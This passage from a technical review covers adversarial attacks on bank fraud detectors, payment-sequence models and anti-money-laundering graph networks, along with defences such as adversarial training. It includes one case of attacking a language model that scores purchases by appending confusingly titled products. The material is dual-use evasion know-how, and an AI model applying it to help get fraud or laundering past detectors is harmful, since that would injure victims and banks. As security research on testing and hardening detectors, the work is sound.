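| Random forest | 63% | 99.5% | 93% |
| Active learning | 54% | 99.9% | 100% |
| XGBoost | 80% | 93% | 69% |
| Neural network | 85% | 85% | 44% |
| BankSealer | 95% | 45% | 6% |

Except with active learning, the observed share of victims detected is lower than independent alerts would produce, so the alerts must cluster on certain victims. If a detector flagged either all of a victim's transfers or none, the share of victims it detected would equal the share of transfers it flagged. BankSealer comes close, flagging 5% of transfers and detecting 6% of victims. The clustering makes sense because transfers from one account share a customer history and a new recipient, and an early fraud that passes becomes part of the history the bank uses to judge the next one. The number of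 transfers also varied between victims, which would lower the detection rate somewhat even if the alerts were independent.

A bank can therefore infer little from an evasion rate per payment about how many attacks will succeed from start to finish. The random forest and the neural network differ by 22 points in the first column of figures and by 49 points in the last.

Carminati and colleagues consider the risk of an alert a serious deterrent, since even in scenario 3 the thief had only a 32% chance of completing a series of transfers without the random forest raising an alert. But an alert can't stop transfers that have already gone through. The €650,507 stolen in scenario 1 amounts to about €8,100 per victim, or three to four transfers. That is about half what a 63% evasion rate would suggest, probably because the researchers stopped counting at the first alert, although their formula adds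 up every transfer that passes. A thief using stolen credentials and a mule's account may well accept an alert after stealing €8,100.

### Searching with queries

Query-based attacks use the target model's outputs instead of a surrogate, which requires data. Cartella and colleagues adapted three such attacks from image recognition. ZOO (zeroth-order optimization) requires the model's score, while Boundary and HopSkipJump require only its decision. These two start from a record that the model accepts and move it towards the fraudulent one while keeping it accepted.

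The main experiment used an XGBoost model and the German Credit data, a public set of 1,000 loan applications, with risky applications standing in for frauds. All three attacks failed every time when run unmodified. The attack software was set to a threshold of 0.5 and stopped as soon as the score fell below it, but the model refused every application that scored above 0.192. The software therefore counted an application with a score of 0.3 as a success even though the model still refused it. Detectors of rare fraud often have thresholds far below 0.5, so a tester who runs standard attack software without checking the threshold could wrongly conclude that the model is safe.

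Once the software had the right threshold, each attack succeeded on all 82 risky applications that the model had correctly refused. But 87% of the values that HopSkipJump produced were impossible, such as fractions where the field allows only 0 or 1. The figure was 48% for Boundary and 2% for ZOO. Correcting the values during the search removed all the impossible ones without lowering the success rate.

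Cartella and colleagues also wanted the altered applications to get past a human reviewer, so they changed the measure of distance. Let h be 1 for a field that reviewers check and 0 for any other, and let v be the field's importance to the model, from 0 to 1. Each change to the field then counts with the weight

αh + β[(1 − h)(1 − v) + hv],

where α and β are settings between 0 and 1. With both set to 1, a change to a checked field of importance 0.8 has a weight of 1.8, and a change to an unchecked field of the same importance has a weight of 0.2. The attack therefore prefers fields that influence the model and that nobody looks at. With this measure, Boundary changed 214 checked fields across the 82 applications instead of 592, or fewer than three per application instead of about seven. HopSkipJump and ZOO improved by only about 16%. No reviewers took part in the experiment. The researchers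 assumed that reviewers would check ten of the 20 fields, and a real underwriter might look elsewhere.

The 100% success rate is less alarming than it sounds because the attacks had no perturbation budget and could change 16 of the 20 fields even in the strictest test. Success means only that the model accepts at least one of the permitted applications. Some changes were small, though. In one case, ZOO lowered the score from 0.275 to 0.127 by changing only the category of the applicant's checking account. A lender that holds the account could check that field in its own records.

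Attacks succeeded much less often against a real system. In a separate test, Cartella and colleagues used a surrogate model to alter 44 fraudulent transactions, then submitted them to a production fraud detector whose details are confidential. The system gave 35 of them a lower risk score than the originals and automatically accepted six, or 13.6%. With so few transactions, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be from about 6% to 27%. This test is still the most direct evidence here that altered transactions can pass a working detector, although the attacker in this research has the training data.

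Cartella and colleagues don't report how many queries their attacks needed. Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues (2025), in *Boundary on the Table*, describe an attack that uses only the model's decisions. It succeeded over 95% of the time in at most ten iterations against eight models trained on credit-card applications, but iterations aren't the same as queries. The attack first searches for the decision boundary by repeatedly halving the distance, then adjusts the record one feature at a time, with a query for each adjustment. With 15 features and ten adjustments each, the second stage alone could take 150 queries. The attack also chooses which features to change from their SHAP values, which measure how much each feature contributes to a prediction. Computing those normally takes many scores from the model, which an attacker who sees only decisions doesn't have.

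We can't tell from either experiment how many queries an attack on a payment model would take. HopSkipJump does work on payment data. In a partial check by Zeng and colleagues, it cut the PR-AUC of an XGBoost card-fraud model to 0.002, but the attack could change anonymised features without restriction.

### Transferring examples between models

In *Foe for Fraud*, Fok, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report the highest transfer rate for card fraud. They trained a logistic model on a public set of 284,807 European card payments from 2013 and attacked it with FGSM. At ε = 2.2, the model's recall fell from 0.92 to 0.56. They then gave the 36 frauds that had fooled the logistic model to a random forest trained on the same payments, and the forest missed 34 of them (94%).

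That percentage excludes the frauds on which the attack had already failed. The logistic model originally caught about 90 frauds in the test set, so the 34 that fooled both models are about 38% of those the attacker started with.

The more serious problem is that the attack relied on features that nobody can set directly. The card data, which served as a control in FraudBench, has 30 features, and 28 of them are anonymous mixtures made by principal component analysis (PCA). The attack moved every feature by 2.2. In one altered fraud, a PCA feature went from 0.03 to 2.23, while the amount fell from 19.73 to 17.53 and the time moved by 2.2 seconds. Amount and time are the only two fields a thief can set, and the attack barely changed them. Without the original fields behind the PCA features, no one can tell whether any real payment would produce the altered record.

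Fok and colleagues also found that recall stayed at 0.56 however far they raised ε above 2.2, which is hard to explain. Under FGSM, a logistic model's z value falls by the same amount for every unit of ε, so recall should have continued towards zero unless something in the software limited the changes. They suggest that larger changes push the frauds too far from realistic data, but a logistic model does not assess whether its input is realistic.

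An experiment by Carminati and colleagues had much lower transfer rates. They assumed an insider who could write computed features directly into the bank's system, and used three gradient methods to attack a neural network. Two of the methods fooled the network over 98% of the time and the third 12%. A random forest trained on the same data and features misclassified only 16% of the examples from each of the first two methods and 9% from the third. One likely reason for the lower rates is that their simplest method changes one feature at a time and stops once the network misclassifies the record, whereas FGSM moved all thirty features by a large amount. A record that only just crosses one model's decision boundary may still fall on the fraud side of another's.

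### Learning from refused payments

Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025), in *FRAUD-RLA*, designed an attack for a thief who has stolen cards and no data. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives rewards and gradually favours the actions that pay. They divide a payment into three parts,

x = (x_c, x_k, x_u),

where the attacker controls x_c (such as the amount), knows but cannot change x_k (such as the card's details) and doesn't know x_u (such as the card's past payments). In each round, a small neural network uses x_k to produce a normal distribution over the values of x_c. The attack draws one set of values, submits the payment and receives a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it doesn't. An algorithm called proximal policy optimization then shifts the distribution towards payments that pass, in limited steps so that one lucky result doesn't change it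 too much.

Every query is an attempted fraud, so the attacker has to make money while still learning to evade the detector. The attacker doesn't try to keep each payment close to an original record, because investigators look at only the few payments the system flags.

The targets were a random forest and a neural network, each combined with a rule that rejected any payment with a value among the most extreme 10%. For comparison, the researchers used mimicry, which draws the values the attacker controls from a distribution fitted to genuine payments and so requires a sample of them. The table shows results on simulated card payments. The success rates are averaged from the first attempt onwards, so they include attempts made while the attack was still learning.

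| Detector | What the attacker controls | First 300 attempts | First 1,000 | First 4,000 | Best mimicry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | All features | 15% | 37% | 75% | 86% |
| Random forest | Payment fields only | 24% | 25% | 28% | 26% |
| Neural network | All features | 72% | 86% | 89% | 90% |
| Neural network | Payment fields only | 80% | 93% | 97% | 33% |

In the rows marked "payment fields only", the attacker doesn't know the history of the card or the terminal, as is usual for someone with a stolen card. Against the random forest, the success rate reached 28% after 4,000 attempts, barely better than mimicry, and the forest already missed 18% of ordinary frauds. Against the neural network, the same attack reached 97%. The attack was therefore effective against only one of the two detectors in the most realistic setting, although Lunghi and colleagues present it as effective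 overall. The random forest also held up best under black-box attack in scenarios 2 and 3 of the bank-transfer experiment, so the choice of model matters. The forest was still hardly secure, since it missed 60% of the attacker's transfers.

On the 2013 card data, the attack did better against the random forest. With half the features unknown and another quarter fixed, its success rate rose from 46% over the first 300 attempts to 64% over 4,000. But Lunghi and colleagues chose at random which PCA features were unknown, fixed or controlled by the attacker. Each PCA feature mixes several original variables, so the features the attacker controls in that test may include the card's history.

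The attack also uses up cards, because a refusal can block the card in the researchers' model. With payment fields only, the random forest refused about 228 of the first 300 payments and 2,880 of the first 4,000, while the neural network refused only about 60 of the first 300. The experiment left out delayed blocks, so the attacker learned the true outcome of each payment at once. The training data contained as many frauds as genuine payments, and a detector adjusted to real fraud rates could behave quite differently.

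### What a criminal would need

Carminati and colleagues consider a bank dataset the hardest requirement for an attacker to meet, since banks rarely release their data. An attacker could get one through an insider or a data breach, though, and the study's results suggest that it would stay useful for a long time. The black-box attacker's data ended in August 2013, about eighteen months before the transfers under attack, but worked about as well as the detector's own training data. The synthetic frauds shared a design, which probably made the old data look more useful than it would otherwise be, but a bank should not assume that an old leak is harmless.

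Whether an attacker can realistically know the victim's transaction history depends on the type of fraud. A thief who has taken over an online bank account can read the list of past transfers. A thief who has bought a card number usually can't see past purchases without infecting the cardholder's device. In a doctoral thesis based partly on industrial data, Lunghi (2025) found that fraudsters know little about the cards they steal. The surrogate attack on bank transfers is therefore a reasonable model of account takeover but a poor model of card fraud, which FRAUD-RLA's assumptions fit better.

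Unlimited queries are the least realistic assumption. Stolen cards cost money, automatic checks limit how often a thief can use each one, and the bank may retrain the model in the meantime. *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (2026), which presents a model for the payment company Antom, gives rare data on what happens after a refusal. In a group of 374 payment histories, most of them labelled as evasion, the next attempt was at the same merchant 95.6% of the time, and the median gap was 4.8 minutes. In one case the fraudster changed the card after the first refusal, changed both card and device after the second, and succeeded on the third attempt, 120 seconds after the first. The researchers selected this group for its rapid retries, so it isn't typical of all fraud. The data show fraudsters using refusals as feedback, but only over a handful of attempts, and they swapped whole cards and devices instead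 of adjusting numbers. An organised group with thousands of cards could make more attempts, but nobody has established how many cards an attack would need.

It is unrealistic to assume that any attacker outside the bank can edit PCA features. Results that depend on this assumption can show that a model is sensitive to its inputs, but not how often real frauds would get past it.

These restrictions can change which attack is best. Lunghi, Simitsis and Bontempi (2024) tested existing adversarial attacks under the conditions of card fraud detection, and an attack that submitted random samples beat all of them. In the FRAUD-RLA experiments, when the attacker controlled only the payment fields, the best form of mimicry against the random forest also drew each value uniformly at random. The 2024 paper concludes that running existing attacks against a fraud detector is not a viable way to test its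 security. A bank that does so should at least include random payments in the test, because a detector can resist an elaborate attack and still let a crude one through. In a review of the field, Lunghi, Simitsis and Bontempi (2026) note that researchers have developed only a few attacks specifically for card fraud detection.

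## Attacks on models that read a customer's transaction history

Some models take a customer's individual payments as input, in order, rather than counts and averages. Each payment includes its merchant category, amount and time. Banks use these models to predict whether a customer will default on a loan, leave the bank or commit fraud.

These models process payments much as a language model processes words. Each model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for every merchant category. It looks up the embedding for each payment's category and combines the embeddings across the history into one prediction.

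An attacker can do less to a payment history than to a text. A writer can change any word before submitting a document, but a customer can't change last week's payments, because the bank keeps the record. The customer can only make new ones. Breckenridge, Fábrega and colleagues (2026), in *πCreds*, write this as a cost. If x is the old history and x′ the new one,

c(x, x′) = the total price of the added purchases, if x′ begins with the whole of x; otherwise ∞.

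### What one extra purchase does

Suppose a loan applicant's account shows these five payments, and the applicant then buys a book.

| | Time | Merchant category | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monday 09:10 | Grocery store | €38.20 |
| 2 | Tuesday 12:40 | Restaurant | €14.00 |
| 3 | Wednesday 18:05 | Cash machine | €200.00 |
| 4 | Friday 23:50 | Betting | €50.00 |
| 5 | Saturday 00:20 | Cash machine | €100.00 |
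| Added | Saturday 10:15 | Bookshop | €9.50 |

The attack leaves the first five rows unchanged and adds a sixth for the purchase of a book. It costs the applicant at most €9.50, since they keep the book. Removing the betting payment would have an infinite cost because it is impossible.

In a model based on averages, the average payment would fall from €80.44 to €68.62 whatever the applicant bought for €9.50. In a sequence model, the type of shop matters too, and so may its place at the end. A common design, the gated recurrent unit (GRU), reads the payments in order and updates a running summary h after each one. After the sixth payment,

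h₆ = (1 − z) · h₅ + z · g,

where g is the new content that the network computes from the payment and the summary so far, and z, between 0 and 1, is the share of the old summary that it replaces. Say one number in the summary stands at 0.8 after five payments, and the bookshop produces g = −0.5 and z = 0.4. The number becomes 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × (−0.5) = 0.28, so one cheap purchase has removed about two-thirds of it. Whether that makes the applicant look safer depends on the trained weights, and an attacker needs some way to find a purchase that does.

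### How the attacks choose payments

*Adversarial Attacks on Deep Models for Financial Transaction Records* (Fursov, Morozov and colleagues, 2021) adapts two methods from research on text. The first is a version of FGSM. Because merchant categories are discrete, the attack works on their embeddings. It moves a category's embedding in the direction that raises the loss, then picks the real category whose embedding is closest to the result. It repeats this for up to 30 steps.

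The second method, Sampling Fool, uses a generative model to keep the payments plausible. The model was trained on real histories to predict hidden payments from the rest. The attack draws likely payments from this model to generate at least 100 candidate histories and keeps the one that most misleads the classifier. A hybrid of the two methods uses the gradient but rejects any category to which the generative model assigns too low a probability in its context.

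Both main methods have one version that replaces payments anywhere in the history, which no customer could do, and another that only adds payments to the end.

The researchers ran the attacks on four datasets from three financial institutions. Two of the models predict a customer's age group. Nobody has an obvious reason to attack these, but they show how sensitive such models are. The other two predict whether a customer will leave the bank and whether a borrower will default. For each task, the researchers trained the target model on 65% of the data and a surrogate on the other 35%. The black-box attacker therefore never sees the target model but has labelled histories from the same institution, which few outsiders could get.

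### How many predictions changed

The table shows results for the gradient attack when the target and the surrogate were both GRUs. The attack appended four payments to each history, or six for loan default. When it replaced payments instead, it changed 1.8 to 8.7 of them on average.

| Task | Average history | Accuracy before attack | Changed by appending, black-box | Changed by replacing, black-box | Changed by appending, white-box |
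|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age group, first dataset | 86 payments | 56% | 53% | 51% | 100% |
| Age group, second dataset | 43 payments | 66% | 81% | 79% | 95% |
| Customer leaving | 48 payments | 67% | 54% | 53% | 65% |
| Loan default | 268 payments | 86% | 56% | 33% | 86% |

Appending new payments worked at least as well as replacing existing ones in all four black-box tests, although on the first age dataset it used about twice as many payments. Limiting an attacker to new payments therefore gives a bank little protection by itself.

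The "changed" columns give the share of predictions that differed after the attack. Fursov and colleagues call the remainder "adversarial accuracy" and describe it as the share of correct answers, but their formula compares the new prediction with the old one and ignores the true label. Some of the changed predictions may have been wrong to begin with, so these figures give only a range for accuracy after the attack. For loan default, accuracy fell from 86% to between 30% and 58%. For predicting which customers will leave, the range is 13% to 79%, so accuracy may not have fallen. Like FraudBench's flip counts, the changed predictions also include false alarms, which don't help a dishonest borrower.

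Sampling Fool was usually weaker when it appended payments. With two added payments, it changed 51% and 75% of predictions on the two age datasets and 38% of predictions about whether a customer would leave. With six, it changed 27% of default predictions. Choosing the two payments one after the other raised the result on the second age dataset to 88%. Fursov and colleagues write that changing no more than two payments fools a model at least 80% of the time, but the 88% result is the only one of their main black-box results that fits this description.

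Adding more payments made the attacks more effective. Long histories were harder to attack because a few new payments make up a smaller part of them, which fits the low figure for loan default. The amounts of the added payments mattered less. In a test on the first age dataset, a single appended payment changed 91% of predictions with a spending limit of 300 currency units, 80% with a limit of 1,000 and 99% with a limit of 10,000. The researchers conclude that the model relies mainly on the merchant category. These rates are far above the 53% achieved with four payments in the black-box test, so this attack probably had access to the target model.

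An attacker whose surrogate has a different architecture from the target may lose most of the attack's effect or none of it. When the surrogate was a convolutional network and the target was a recurrent network (an LSTM), appending four payments changed only 20% of predictions on the second age dataset, compared with 81% when both models were GRUs. On the first age dataset, the mismatched pair changed 70% of predictions, compared with 53% for the two GRUs.

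### A detector and adversarial training

Fursov and colleagues tested two defences. The first is a separate GRU that classifies each history as attacked or real. Half of the test histories were attacked, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Attack | Age group, first | Age group, second | Customer leaving | Loan default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling Fool, replacing | 50% | 62% | 66% | 42% |
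| Gradient, replacing | 49% | 95% | 80% | 95% |
| Sampling Fool, appending | 99.8% | 98.6% | 96.7% | 98.8% |
| Gradient, appending | 100% | 99.5% | 99.1% | 100% |

The detector catches nearly all the appended payments, which a customer could make. It fails against the version of Sampling Fool that replaces payments and against the gradient attack on the first age dataset, neither of which a customer can carry out.

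Appended payments are easy to spot partly because they always come last, so the detector has to check only the end of the history. The gradient attack also keeps choosing the same few categories, about 15 of the 187 in the first age dataset. Its histories were less plausible under the generative model than those with categories picked uniformly at random. Sampling Fool's additions were much more varied, but only 58% of them were in categories the customer had used before. The experiment doesn't cover the case where the customer makes ordinary purchases after the planted ones, which would then no longer be at the end.

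Attacked histories would also be much rarer at a bank than in the test. If one history in 1,000 were attacked, and the detector were wrong on 1.2% of both attacked and real histories, in line with the 98.8% in the table, about 92% of its alerts would be false. The attacks in the test also did not try to evade the detector. *Concealed Adversarial attacks on neural networks for sequential data* (Sokerin, Anikin and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack on time-series models that misleads both the classifier and a trained detector. The detector's high accuracy in the test is therefore weak evidence of how well it would catch an attacker who knows about it.

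The second defence is adversarial training, which adds attacked histories with their correct labels to the training data. When the model was trained and tested on the same attack, about 15,000 such histories were enough to make it resist most of the attacks on the second age dataset. Sampling Fool still worked, though less well, because it draws on a wide range of likely payments and so gives the model less of a pattern to learn.

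### A competition between attackers and defenders

In *Designing an attack-defense game* (Zaytsev, Kovaleva and colleagues, 2023), teams attacked and defended models that predict loan default from a customer's last 300 payments. Attackers could change up to ten payments but had to keep the amounts within the normal range for the category. They could replace existing payments, which gave them more freedom than a real borrower has.

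With full access to a GRU model, the best team lowered the model's area under the ROC curve from about 0.69 to 0.25 in around two weeks. A random ranking would score 0.5, so the attacked model tended to rank defaulters as safer than borrowers who repaid. When the teams attacked each other's models without seeing them, the area fell by only about 0.05 on average.

The organisers then studied the leading models in more detail. Their main attack tried 1,000 replacements at each of ten steps and kept the one that most worsened a surrogate model's predictions. The table gives the area under the ROC curve for four of the models. The boosting models are tree ensembles that use totals and averages for each merchant category.

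| Model under attack | No attack | Attack designed on the GRU | Attack designed on the boosting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| GRU, averaged over random samples of the history | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Boosting model | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.38 |
| Several boosting models with a filter | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.72 |

Each attack ruined the performance of the model it was designed on but barely affected the other type of model. This looks much safer than the results of Fursov and colleagues, where black-box attacks changed over half of the predictions. The difference is partly due to the studies' different measures. A small shift in score can change the prediction for a borderline customer, but the area under the ROC curve falls only if many customers change places in the ranking. Fursov and colleagues also used surrogates with the same architecture as the target.

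On a second dataset, on customers leaving a bank, changing three payments lowered a GRU's area under the ROC curve from 0.77 to 0.37. Changing five lowered it only slightly further, to 0.34.

The filter in the last row is a classifier that checks each payment separately and drops those that an attacker probably added. The winning defence team used it without losing accuracy on ordinary data. However, the organisers trained it on examples of attacks and did not report an attack designed to evade it. They consider keeping the model secret the most effective defence, but a bank that relied on secrecy would be badly exposed if the model leaked.

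### Payment foundation models

Since 2025, payment companies have published much larger models of this kind. These foundation models first learn general patterns from large amounts of unlabelled data, and the companies then adapt them to particular tasks. In *PRAGMA*, Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues (2026) trained a model for the bank Revolut on 24 billion events from 26 million customers by making it fill in hidden parts of their histories. They then adapted it to tasks including credit scoring and fraud detection. *TREASURE* (Yeh, Saini and colleagues, 2025) describes Visa's model, which learned from about six billion card payments, mainly by predicting each cardholder's next one. On an internal measure, it detected abnormal payments 111% better than Visa's existing system. *CADENCE* (2026) lists similar models at Nubank and Featurespace.

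Neither the Revolut nor the Visa evaluation includes an attacker who adds payments to mislead the model. Ostroukhov and colleagues did test the effect of late-arriving data by removing the latest events from each history, and fraud precision and recall fell by at most 0.2%. But which events were missing depended only on delays in the bank's systems, so the result cannot be used to predict the effect of payments chosen to mislead the model.

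Revolut's model also reads a customer profile, which might limit an attack. The profile includes facts such as the date of the first top-up, which a new purchase can't alter. Adding the profile raised the smallest version's fraud recall by 85.6%. If the model relies heavily on facts like these, a few extra purchases may do less damage, but this would need testing.

The model in *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* has been tested against real fraudsters. From June to October 2026, Ant International ran it on live payments alongside two older models, and its loss rate was 37.88% lower than that of the company's XGBoost model. The company assigned payments to the three models at random, so a fraudster who retried would often face a different model and had little chance to learn the new one's weaknesses. Losses could differ once one model scores every payment. In practice, the closest thing to an appended-payment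 attack is account nurturing, in which a fraudster builds up a harmless-looking history before using an account for fraud. The company reports that the model's internal representations distinguish this pattern.

Sokerin, Kovaleva and colleagues (2025), in *Looking around you*, ran the appended-payment gradient attack on CoLES, a smaller pretrained model that learns from unlabelled histories by recognising which pieces belong to the same customer. The attack made CoLES less accurate at predicting which customers would leave a bank, so pretraining did not remove the weakness in this model. Accuracy fell less when the model also used information from other customers' histories, which the attacker can't change.

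### Language models that score purchases

Breckenridge and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B, a general language model, lists of 20 real Amazon purchases and had it rate the buyer's knowledge of electronics on a ten-point scale. Without an attack, the model's rating differed by an average of 0.45 points from the nearest of three ratings from larger language models.

The attacker could only append real products at their real prices, and the system ignored anything under $10. A budget of $20, enough for two purchases at most, raised the average error to 1.24 points, and $100 raised it to 1.75. Adding a single purchase was generally most effective. The attack favoured products whose titles might confuse the model, such as non-electronic items with electronics words in their names. A model limited to merchant categories wouldn't have this weakness, because it doesn't use product titles.

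The task wasn't credit or fraud, and the attack pushed ratings away from the reference in either direction, so a dishonest applicant who needs a higher score might have less success. But the search was simple, and Breckenridge and colleagues regard their figures as a lower bound. They suggest ignoring purchases newer than some minimum age, which would force an attacker to plan ahead. A lender could probably do that for a loan application, but a fraud detector could not, because it has to judge the newest payments.

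## Attacks on money-laundering models that read payment networks

Money launderers usually move money through many payments and several accounts. They may collect small deposits in one account (fan-in), spread money across many (fan-out), or send it through a circle of accounts until it returns to its source (a cycle). Each payment can look ordinary alone, so an AML model has to examine how the accounts connect. A graph neural network does this by treating accounts as points and payments as arrows between them, and scoring each payment partly from nearby payments.

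On simulated data, models that read payment networks can work much better than models that score payments one at a time. Shahbazi, Sasani and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable and Trustworthy AI for Anti-Money Laundering*, used a public IBM dataset of 5.1 million simulated payments, of which 0.1% were laundering. Their best graph network reached a PR-AUC of 0.65, compared with 0.38 for XGBoost with the same features. A graph network of similar size but more conventional design reached only 0.34, so the advantage depends on how the graph network handles payments.

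### How a graph network scores a payment

Suppose three accounts make these payments.

| Payment | Sender | Receiver | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | €4,000 |
| 2 | A | B | €3,000 |
| 3 | B | C | €6,900 |
| 4 | C | A | €6,800 |

The network stores a list of numbers for each account, called its state. In each round, every payment carries a message from its sender to its receiver, computed from the sender's state and the payment's own details. The receiver combines the messages and updates its state:

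new state of v = UPDATE(old state of v, sum of the messages arriving at v).

For simplicity, suppose every state starts as the number 1 and a message is the sender's state plus the amount in thousands. B receives 5 from payment 1 and 4 from payment 2, a total of 9. C receives 7.9. In the next round, B's message to C also reflects what B received from A, so after two rounds C's state contains information about A. The network then computes a score for payment 3 from the states of B and C and the payment's details. *Graph Neural Networks for Financial Fraud Detection* (Cheng, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes the same procedure for detecting fraudulent transactions.

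An ordinary graph allows only one arrow from A to B, so it must merge payments 1 and 2 and lose their separate amounts and times. A multigraph keeps an arrow for each payment. *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis* (Heijmans, Bilgi and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 91% of all payments in the IBM datasets are between pairs of accounts with more than one payment in the same direction.

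Separate arrows are still not enough to detect fan-in, because a simple sum doesn't show whether two payments came from the same account or different ones. Egressy, von Niederhäusern and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Powerful Graph Neural Networks for Directed Multigraphs*, solve this with port numbers. They number each account's senders by the date of their first payment, so if A is the first to pay B, both of A's payments carry a 1, and a payment from the next new sender carries a 2. Their network also sends messages backwards to capture where an account's money went, and marks the account under examination to detect a chain of payments that returns to it. They prove that a sufficiently powerful network with these three additions can, in theory, detect any pattern of payments. *MEGA* (2024) instead combines the payments between each pair of accounts before combining the results across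 senders, while keeping a separate record of each payment.

### Rerouting one payment

A graph network's score for a payment can change even if nobody alters that payment. If A sends payment 2 to C instead of B, the total arriving at B falls from 9 to 5 and the total at C rises from 7.9 to 11.9. This changes the score for payment 3, which depends on both accounts.

Heijmans and colleagues built an attack that searches for useful changes of this kind. It changes a payment's receiver but not its sender, amount or time. Using gradients requires numbers that can be adjusted gradually, so the researchers write the network as a matrix with one row per account and one column per payment. Each column has −1 in the sender's row, +1 in the receiver's row and 0 elsewhere.

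| | Payment 1 | Payment 2 | Payment 3 | Payment 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| B | +1 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | +1 | −1 |

Rerouting payment 2 to C changes its column from (−1, +1, 0) to (−1, 0, +1) and leaves the other columns unchanged. Earlier attacks on graph networks used a matrix with one entry for each pair of accounts, which cannot show which of the two payments from A to B was rerouted.

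The search has four parts:

1. Relaxation: the attack gives each payment a probability p of rerouting and divides p among the possible new receivers. If payment 2 has p = 0.7, its column becomes (−1, 0.3, 0.7), because C is the only other account available. B then receives 30% of the message and C receives 70%, which makes their totals 6.2 and 10.7. The gradient shows whether a higher or lower p would hide more laundering.
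2. Budget: the probabilities may add up to at most Δ, the number of payments the attacker may reroute. If Δ is 1 and a gradient step raises payments 1 and 2 to 0.4 and 0.8, the attack subtracts 0.1 from each.
3. Sampling: a real payment goes to one account, so the attack uses the final probabilities to draw complete networks in which every payment has a single receiver. On the IBM data it draws 50 and keeps the one that lowers the detector's PR-AUC the most.
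4. Blocks: the smaller of the two IBM datasets in the main test has 5.1 million payments and 515,000 accounts, or about 2.6 trillion combinations of payment and new receiver. The attack therefore works on a small block of payments and receivers at a time. It periodically replaces the half of the payments with the lowest probabilities.

### Counting cycles to measure plausibility

Defining a small change to a network is harder than defining one to an image, as Sun, Dou and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Graph Data*, point out. Nobody can check a network of a million payments by eye, so Heijmans and colleagues count 2-cycles, where two accounts pay each other, and 3-cycles, where money can travel through three accounts and back. If c₂ and c₃ are the counts before the attack, c₂′ and c₃′ the counts afterwards, and n the number of accounts, the penalty is

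[(c₂ − c₂′)² + (c₃ − c₃′)²] / 2n.

Repeated payments from one account to another count only once. The example starts with no 2-cycles and one 3-cycle, from A to B to C and back to A. Rerouting payment 2 leaves the 3-cycle in place, because payment 1 still connects A to B. But A now pays C, and C already pays A, which creates a 2-cycle, so the penalty is 1/6.

The attack adds the penalty, multiplied by a weight λ, to the quantity it minimises. In tests on artificial networks, a λ of 0.05 greatly reduced the change in the cycle counts and weakened the attack by less than one point of PR-AUC. Larger weights weakened the attack further without preserving the counts much better.

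However, these totals cover the whole network, so an attack could break a cycle in one place and create one in another without changing them. An investigator looking at either customer might still notice. The penalty also ignores account balances. In the example, B receives only €4,000 after the rerouting but still sends €6,900 to C. B may have other money, but the attack doesn't check. The mismatch resembles that of the loan whose instalment no longer matches its amount.

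### How much detection suffered

The artificial networks each had 8,192 accounts and about 49,000 payments. The model had to identify which of eleven patterns each account belonged to, such as fan-in, cycles of two to six payments, and scatter-gather, where money spreads out from one account and collects again in another. Average PR-AUC across the patterns fell from 0.99 to 0.80 when the attack could reroute 10% of the payments. It fell most for cycles of five and six payments, to below 0.60, and much less for scatter-gather.

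Some of this fall may not come from model errors, because the researchers' formula compares the model's predictions on the altered network with labels from the original network. If rerouting breaks the only cycle an account belonged to, a model that stops reporting the cycle is correct but is scored as wrong. The IBM experiment avoids this problem because laundered money remains laundered whichever criminal receives it.

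In the IBM experiment, the attacker can reroute only illicit payments, and only to accounts that send or receive at least one illicit payment. The model scores payments rather than accounts, and the attack doesn't use the cycle penalty. When the attacker could reroute half of the illicit payments, PR-AUC fell by up to a fifth. When the limit was 5% or less, it fell by less than 5%. In the dataset with more laundering, the test period contains 1,611 illicit payments, so these limits are about 800 and 80 payments. Random rerouting under the same rules did much less damage.

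Shahbazi and colleagues reported a PR-AUC of 0.65 for their graph network. If the attack lowered that score by a fifth, it would be about 0.52, still well above XGBoost's 0.38. The comparison is rough because their network has a different design from the one attacked, but the attack does not appear to remove the advantage of using the payment network.

The results also depend on the model and the data. Heijmans and colleagues repeated the attack on a second graph network, Multi-PNA, which combines messages using their average, spread and extremes as well as their number. They also tested the original network, Multi-GIN, against an attacker who can send any payment to any account. The table shows the relative fall in PR-AUC.

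| Attacker and model | Budget | Optimised attack | Random rerouting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launderers, Multi-PNA, more laundering | 50% of illicit payments | about 3% | 2% |
| Launderers, Multi-PNA, less laundering | 50% of illicit payments | about 24% | 4% |
| Unrestricted, Multi-GIN, four datasets | 10% of all payments | 39–70% | 19–64% |

The last row is the least relevant to a bank, though it looks the most alarming. Ten percent of all payments in the test period is about 86,000 payments in the smaller dataset with more laundering, nearly all of them between people unconnected to the launderer. The survey *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) likewise warns that many attacks assume a freedom to rewrite connections that real adversaries may not have.

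### Training on rerouted payments

Heijmans and colleagues then used the attack for adversarial training. On the artificial networks, they generated new reroutings at every training step. Under the 10% attack, the models trained this way had a PR-AUC of about 0.88, compared with 0.80 without the defence. Their performance without an attack stayed near 0.99. Training with only 0.5% of payments rerouted gave nearly all of the benefit.

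On the IBM data, the researchers fine-tuned the existing model while rerouting 20% of the illicit payments. When an attacker rerouted half of the illicit payments, the fine-tuned model lost about as much performance as the undefended model lost to random rerouting. Training with 10% rerouted worked less well on the dataset with more laundering. Without an attack, performance changed by at most 1.3 percentage points in either direction, and it rose slightly for the models trained at 20%. The rise might be due to the defended models' extra training, and each dataset had only one undefended model for comparison.

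When the researchers trained the model against the unrestricted attacker, its PR-AUC without an attack fell more, by 2.0 to 6.5 points, and on two of the four datasets the defended model did worse than the undefended one at attack budgets up to 2%. Training against changes that launderers can't make may therefore leave a bank with a worse detector in ordinary use.

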